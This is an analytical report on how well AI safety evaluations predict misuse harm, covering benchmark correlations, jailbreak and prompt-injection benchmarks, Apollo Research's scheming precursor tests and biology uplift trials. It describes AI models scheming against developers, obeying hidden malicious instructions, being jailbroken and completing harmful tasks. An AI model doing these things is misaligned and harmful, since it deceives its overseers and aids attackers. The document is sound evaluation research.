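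R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This gives (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45) / 0.19, or 26.3%. Adding the benchmark improves the prediction by only 1.3 percentage points. A study would need about 440 models for an 80% chance of detecting such a small gain at the usual 5% significance level.

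A correlation of 0.9 between a dangerous-capability benchmark and another test is realistic. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most covered the ordinary science someone would need to learn first, and only 304 dealt specifically with hazards. The models' ranking on those 304 questions had a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the full set. The full set includes the 304 questions, which raises the correlation, but only slightly because they make up just 8% of it.

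We should expect a good test of dangerous capability to correlate strongly with general ability, because a model that reasons better and knows more biology can give better help to anyone working on biology, including someone who wants to cause an epidemic. A test without that correlation would be suspect. Similarly, a medical licensing exam can favour people who did well at school and still be a fair test of medical knowledge.

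A high correlation with the index doesn't make the benchmark's score wrong, as this reply points out, or make the benchmark redundant. Suppose the benchmark correlated 0.6 with the outcome rather than 0.5, with everything else the same. Adding it to the index would raise the share of the outcome's variance explained from 25% to 36.8%. The benchmark and the index correlate 0.9 in both examples, so we can't judge from that figure whether the benchmark is worth having. We would need to know how each one relates to the outcome, and nobody has those data for serious misuse.

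A specialised benchmark is also useful when a developer changes one ability and leaves the rest alone. For example, researchers use WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. If unlearning succeeds, the model's WMDP score should fall sharply while its score on a general index barely changes. Correlations across ordinary models are a poor guide to such cases, because few of those models have undergone unlearning.

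### Knowledge, refusal and harmful help

A model's dangerous knowledge helps someone only if the model also cooperates and gives an answer they can use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored highest. This is reasonable evidence that Beam knows no more about dangerous chemistry than models people can already download. But the report notes that the questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a task with several steps.

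Jin and colleagues measured some of these things separately. Besides the knowledge questions, they had an AI tester press each model for hazardous information over five rounds of conversation, and scored how well the model resisted. They also put 200 open-ended technical questions to each model and had another AI model grade how usable the answers were when it gave them. The correlations across the 12 models were modest:

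| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance to pressure | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity of harmful answers | 0.47 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Resistance to pressure and severity of harmful answers | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

With only 12 models, the intervals are too wide to say much about the true correlations, but the individual results are clearer. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Part of that difference probably comes from filters outside the model. Claude Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of the conversation turns, and Jin and colleagues counted these as refusals. A knowledge benchmark wouldn't measure the effect of these filters, which greatly affect what an ordinary user can get.

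In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Agents are models that carry out tasks using software tools. AgentHarm, the closest of the four to misuse, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task the agent completes. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of past tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

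Eighteen models had usable results on the first three of these benchmarks, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Wang and colleagues don't treat this as a fault, since the benchmarks measure different behaviours, but it means a developer can't use one score in place of another. Small samples of models can also mislead. The correlation between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge scores was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across all 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

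Wang and colleagues then compared the benchmarks with outside measures, after removing the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict. They measured general knowledge with two academic tests, MMLU and GPQA. The strongest remaining correlation, 0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm and a test of 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three standard jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals). General knowledge alone had a correlation of only 0.08 with the jailbreak results, so the two tests share something that a measure of general knowledge would not have detected.

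The two tests probably agree because both score willingness to comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore call the result convergent evidence rather than evidence of general safety. After the same adjustment, AgentHarm had a correlation of only 0.13 with a different safety measure, which recorded whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

The 0.72 estimate is also uncertain. The 19 models came from only eight developers, and when Wang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two more models had no AgentHarm score because they couldn't complete the tool-using tasks. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero. Each model also took each test only once.

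AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The model with the best AgentHarm safety score was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 30% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. Its safety score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. This matters for forecasting because a more capable successor might fail less often but would not necessarily refuse more often.

### Scores without a link to outcomes

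None of the outside measures in Wang and colleagues' audit estimates harm in real use, which is typical of the field. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks the designers already knew about, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% used exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Few designers tried to calibrate their scores against a known quantity outside the test.

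Yu and colleagues contrast safety scores with temperature readings. A thermometer's scale has fixed reference points, such as the freezing point of water, so readings from different thermometers mean the same thing. Safety scores have no such reference points, so if a model's toxicity score falls by half, nobody knows whether users encounter half as much harm. Benchmark designers typically treat an automated grader's verdict as the truth. Yu and colleagues argue that without a check against outcomes in the field, the resulting scores fail to track real-world harm.

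Jin and colleagues checked their AI grader against human experts by having three specialists grade 50 of the harmful answers it had scored. The grader put the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.63, but its scores were on average 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to measuring how dangerous any of them is. The experts also judged only written answers, so their grades don't show what anyone could have done with the information.

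As a first step towards calibration, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. In a benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests involved self-harm and about 0.14% were hateful or toxic. Together, these figures imply that for every million requests, the model would fail to refuse about 11 involving self-harm and about 69 that are hateful or toxic. The estimated exposure is therefore about six times as high for hateful or toxic requests, although the failure rate is only 2.2 times as high.

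This works best for common requests. Requests for help with biological weapons are much rarer, and the few people who could act on the answer matter far more than the many who are curious. So a developer would need to know who was asking as well as how often people asked.

### Apollo Research's test of early warnings

The evidence so far comes from comparing tests that researchers mostly treat as alternatives. Developers also use tests of milder skills as early warnings of dangerous ones. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) is a rare attempt to check with data whether such warnings work. It concerns scheming rather than misuse by people. In scheming, an AI system deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal. Apollo also tried to predict the results of another evaluation rather than real-world events.

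In May 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its precursor tests, which covered two skills it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter garbles the word, so the model must find the filter and change it. In another, it has to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex early. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o includes an assessment by Apollo based on these tests. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else.

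Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each level. Apollo later ran both sets of tests on the same 22 models, 100 times per task, and compared the success rates. Because the study compared scores from the same models, it is closer to a test of concurrent validity than of predictive validity, even though Apollo wrote one set of tests months before the other.

Apollo first looked for a precursor score below which no model did well on the scheming tests. Some thresholds had few exceptions, but many of those held only because the bar for doing well on scheming was so high that the claim was almost trivially true. With more useful thresholds, some models below the threshold still scored well on scheming. Apollo also tried to predict the scheming scores directly from the precursor scores, which explained little of the variation. Overall, it judged the precursors'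 predictive power to be low to medium, depending on the analysis, and clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

The easy versions of the precursor tasks were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo says this is because the hard tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight. Without hints, a model had to realise that something was altering its output, which almost never happens in normal use. Even very capable models often didn't check, and scored zero. A developer who used those results to rule out scheming ability could have cleared a model that was quite able to scheme.

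General ability complicates this result too. The precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with an index of general capability, while the scheming scores had a correlation of only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If general ability were all that the two sets of tests had in common, their correlation would be about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412), and the precursor scores would explain only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. The weaker correlation for scheming makes sense because Apollo's tests measure both whether a model can scheme and whether it is inclined to.

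Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than its published papers, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests. Precursors might work better for misuse, because the skills involved are often easier to identify and the user supplies the bad intentions. Apollo advises measuring the capability of interest directly wherever possible. For misuse, the nearest safe equivalent to direct measurement is an uplift trial.

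## Uplift trials scored on written or computer-based tasks

In most uplift trials so far, participants have produced an answer, a plan or a computer program, and researchers have graded it. In the more recent trials, people have scored higher with a model than with the internet alone, sometimes several times higher. But people using a model often score lower than the model alone, and the longer plans they write tend to contain mistakes that would stop the plans from working.

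### How the trials work

Researchers first decide what kind of attacker the participants should represent. Novices represent attackers who need a model to make up for missing training, and biologists with doctorates represent attackers who already have most of that training.

Some trials assign each participant to work either with the model or without it. Others have each participant do some tasks with the model and different tasks without it, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. This second design needs fewer people, but participants may use what they learned from the model on the tasks they do without it.

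The control group can usually use anything on the internet except AI. Excluding AI has become harder because search engines now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results. Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023 as its baseline for biological uplift, so its results reflect what several years of AI progress have added, not what one new model adds to the last.

Researchers score multiple-choice tasks against an answer key. For longer work, graders either follow a rubric, which is a list of points to look for, or use their own expertise to judge whether a plan would succeed. Researchers then calculate the difference or ratio between the two groups' average scores.

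Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone. Suppose people average 20 points out of 100 with the internet and 45 with a model, and the model scores 60 by itself. The uplift is 25 points, or a ratio of 2.25, but the people with the model scored only three quarters of what they could have by copying its answers.

### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer coding tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or without them.

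Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for a multi-part virology design project. Participants in the model condition could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On three of the sets, participants had to select every correct statement from a list. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten, which helps explain why the scores are so low.

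Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the virology project, controls averaged 58.2% and novices with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received a published paper describing the underlying method, so they mainly had to interpret the method rather than find it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and had to drop three of the ten grading criteria for one stage.

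Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, the novices averaged 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts couldn't use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. These differences weaken the result, although controls had the same 90 minutes as the novices with models and did far worse.

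The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, it scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The novices clearly beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

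One explanation is that novices couldn't tell which of the models' answers to trust. About 83% tried to check what a model had told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. People with models were also overconfident. When they reported being 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for controls. In a real procedure, a confident mistake would carry over into the next step instead of just lowering a test score.

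Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from software that classified participants' written comments. The same software found references to model refusals among 22% of controls, who had no model, so its counts are probably rough.

### Ratios and absolute differences

The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, however, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds, since the paper calls the interval an odds-ratio interval.

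Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16-fold, it would have reached about 21%.

On the reported figures, the absolute gain is about 12 percentage points, and novices with models still got more than 80% of the tasks wrong. The ratio also gives a different picture from the difference when we compare tasks:

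| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Virology design project | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest ratio, but the formula for added harm depends on the gain, which is nearly three times as large on the coding task.

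Ratios can also grow very large over a project with several steps. Suppose someone must get three independent steps right, with a 5% chance at each without a model and a 17% chance with one. The chance of completing all three rises from 0.0125% to 0.49%, a 39-fold increase, but more than 99% of attempts still fail.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has made an impossible task possible, and as grounds for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, this result could easily happen by chance. If the true success rate without a model is 10%, a control group of six has a 53% chance of having no successes.

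With graded plans, the ratio between the groups' average scores depends partly on how many easy points the rubric contains. If one group averages 40 points and the other 20, the ratio is 2. Adding 20 points that everyone earns changes the averages to 60 and 40 and the ratio to 1.5, while the difference stays at 20.

### The early trials at RAND and OpenAI

The best-known trials from 2024 found little effect. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan biological attacks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two models. Experts scored how viable the plans were. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the teams with models scored 0.94 times as high as the others, not a significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and teams with the other scored slightly higher.

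The RAND teams used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals. The results therefore reflect the models' safeguards as well as the models' knowledge, so they are weak evidence for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI reduced this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared groups of 25 on research tasks related to biological threats. The overall ratio was 1.15, again not significant. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. People with more training may have gotten more out of the model, but the trial was too small to establish this.

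Neither trial established that the models made no difference, since a study with too few participants can miss a modest effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. A developer would have to set that threshold in advance and could claim safety only if the whole range of plausible effects fell below it.

Cybersecurity has had much less of this kind of research. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine evaluations, and only one, by Meta, covered cybersecurity. Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a hacking challenge with and without a model. It reported no significant effect but gave no figures.

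### Developers' trials of newer models

Anthropic has since reported larger effects, though they vary from trial to trial. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.1 times as high with the model as without it. A later card reported a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task, which was not significant, and a ratio of 2.5 for the newer Claude Opus 4. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists the group sizes for both trials as not provided.

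In another series of trials, biologists wrote a complete protocol for rebuilding a virus from synthetic DNA. The uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 trial compared 10 people who used the model with 11 controls.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the next round, whose participants had PhD-level training in biology but no background in bioweapons or biodefence. Six used only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Each had 16 hours. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

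| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| Threshold for a notable result | | below 1.8 |

The reported average scores were 0.64 of the available points with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a gain of 27 percentage points and a ratio of 1.73. By that ratio, Mythos Preview helped less than Opus 4.5, even though its users made fewer critical mistakes. However, the two models' ratios come from different control groups, and the Opus 4.5 participants had four days rather than three to use their 16 hours, so the ratios are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

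The best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. If the trial had counted only workable protocols, the success rate with the model would have been zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. The scores show progress before anyone succeeds, but the success rate is closer to what an attacker would care about. With 12 participants, however, zero successes is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%.

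In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders had judged it both credibly executable and substantially improved by the model, but none met that standard. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which is one way a person can end up with a worse plan than the model might have written alone.

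Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a chemistry trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls the uplift significant but gives no figures. With groups this small, a standard two-sided rank test would reach the 5% level only if the chemists with the model did better than those without it in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings. In another exercise, five teams planned biological attacks. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled model user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but graders found critical gaps in every plan.

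The same card describes an exercise in which everyone had the model. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and this time the specialists did slightly better. These exercises help show whether a model can make up for missing expertise. They do not measure uplift, because no team worked without the model. The September card reports no comparison with an internet-only group for any of its tests with people, and it states that Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

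### What a person adds to the test

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that red-teaming usually stops once a model produces something harmful, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. Benchmarks don't involve users at all. Such tests miss, for example, that the novices scored half as well as the best model on molecular biology.

Mythos Preview's results also support testing longer tasks. The model passed Anthropic's threshold on two automated virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.94 against a cutoff of 0.80, and scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet the protocols people wrote with it fell well short of the threshold in the uplift trial. The model made about as many critical mistakes when it worked alone, so the participants were not the main reason. The full protocol was either a harder task or a more strictly graded one.

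Anthropic cautions that even a perfect written protocol would leave a large gap between describing the work and doing it in a laboratory. The company does not test the designs that its trials produce. A trial in which novices did physical laboratory work found a much smaller effect than the trial that used written questions.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong things. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than earlier models on the automated virology tasks because it wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned points. The company did not believe the model had become less capable. In a trial with people, a model that encouraged participants to write more could similarly raise their scores without making their plans more workable.

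Most of the trials are far too small to detect changes in how many people succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. To have that chance of detecting an increase from 5% of controls to 25% of people with the model, a trial would need about 77 people in each group. Detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would take about 715 in each. Trials with graded scores need fewer people because a graded score carries more information than a pass or fail, but their results depend more on the choice of rubric.

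The participants also differ from criminals in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist. A determined attacker could spend months on a plan and switch to an easier one if it failed. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid attention, which the trials don't require.

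All of these trials measured uplift at the time of testing, and none followed up to see whether people later misused the models. Developers run their trials shortly before release, and Zhang and colleagues studied models that were mostly already public.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more limited kind of forecast. Researchers would fit a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, use it to estimate each new model's uplift, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This is sensible because trials take so long, but the review contains only nine uplift ratios across four kinds of task, which is too few to fit a regression on several benchmarks. The regression would also still predict the result of a written trial rather than harm.

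## Uplift trials in a physical laboratory

The written trials required no laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Nine people finished the main sequence of tasks, four with the models and five without.

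### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) Most participants were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. After everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

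The five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Staff told participants what to produce but not how, so participants had to find a procedure, choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

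Active Site chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on biology benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so safeguards probably mattered much less than in RAND's written trial. For the internet group, Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI-written answers in search engines. Four of the 76 people later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

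Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who judged them did not know who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial because of limits on the materials they had supplied, but they did so before learning who was in which group.

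The study was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and by Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies helped design and run the study, but the funders had no authority over its design or operation. Ten of the 12 authors worked for Active Site. A finding of little uplift suits AI companies, but the registration and blinding made it hard to steer the main result towards that finding.

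### Completion rates

In the model group, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The table shows these results next to the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
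|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Models helped most with cell culture and least with molecular cloning, the opposite of what had been assumed. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In molecular cloning, the people with models did slightly worse than those without. They did slightly better on the warm-up (82% against 78%) and on measuring RNA (10% against 7%).

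Of the four main tasks, only cell culture came close to statistical significance. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% with a model against 62.5% without, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. This second comparison may be biased because it leaves out everyone who dropped out, and having a model may have influenced who stayed. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck.

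### What the null result rules out

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12%, was roughly 36%. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, was 73%. So few people finished that luck could also have decided which group did better, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

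The result still makes a large absolute gain unlikely. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for a gain of 21.6 points. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 15. Both figures are well above the interval.

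But the planned and predicted gains are 2.1 and 2.3 as ratios, both within the interval for the risk ratio. So models may well have doubled a small success rate without the trial detecting it.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. For the core sequence alone, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because it also drew on the individual tasks, and people with AI did better on most of those. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished,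 and it therefore deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

How far people got in the tasks showed more sign of a benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people have to complete the steps in order, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead until the end. An analysis that took the order of the steps into account put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

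Together, these results suggest that AI gives a modest benefit, mainly in getting people started. The trial does not prove that AI is no help in the laboratory, but the lead on 21 steps does not amount to success in making anything.

### Who used the models, and what they did not have to do

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model group came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

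Some participants probably missed help the models could have given. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although METR notes that images may be useful for troubleshooting. METR's article, written by one of the trial's co-authors, gives this kind of inexperience as one reason a trial might understate what a model can do for a determined user. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, the participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

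*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about this group. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define when the work is new.

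The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or avoid attention. They did the core tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning work often is. Even the nine people who completed all three core tasks had therefore not shown that they could set up a laboratory and make a virus on their own. These omissions make the absolute success rates higher than they would be in real attacks, but they could bias the uplift in either direction, since a model might help more with the missing parts than with the tested ones, or less.

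### Wrong advice in the cloning task

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the same participants, suggests that many failed before their laboratory skills made any difference. The researchers reviewed the model group's conversations and notebooks from the cloning task. They came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose staff had also helped with the original trial.

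To succeed, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, choose a suitable method, and then carry out the work. The first two steps need no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so the main obstacle seemed to be the hands-on work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 people had requested several items, only some of which were right, so they checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

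| Stage of the cloning task | People who got this far | People lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

By this count, 31 people began their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 failed despite having a workable one. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original figures implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56).

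The conversations show that the models frequently gave wrong advice, which helps explain the bad plans. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The poor results were therefore partly due to the models' errors rather than the participants' lab skills. This makes the result less reassuring, since developers can improve a model's advice much faster than a novice can gain years of experience.

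Manual skill remains an obstacle under the new count, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate may also overstate how well the others would have done with such a plan, since the people who planned well may have been more able or more careful. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32%. That would be twice the actual rate and well above the internet group's 18%, but it is closer to a best case than to a likely result.

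The wrong choices also can't all be attributed to the models. People had to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts. The new count also covers only the people who had models. In the original data, they submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without models, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

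Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle low-quality prompts much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, particularly for cloning, but it is based on the models' advice, not on what people did with it. A novice would still have to ask for the advice, trust it and carry it out. In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored well below the models they were using. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose to study these decisions partly because they expected models to be good at them, so the improvement may not extend to the rest of the work.

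### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument about the trial is part of a longer-running one about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, such as skill in handling delicate equipment or a sense of why an experiment has gone wrong. If dangerous work depends on such knowledge, a chatbot that supplies only text may be of limited use. Chan and colleagues conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers, though they also report an opposing view that people overstate them.

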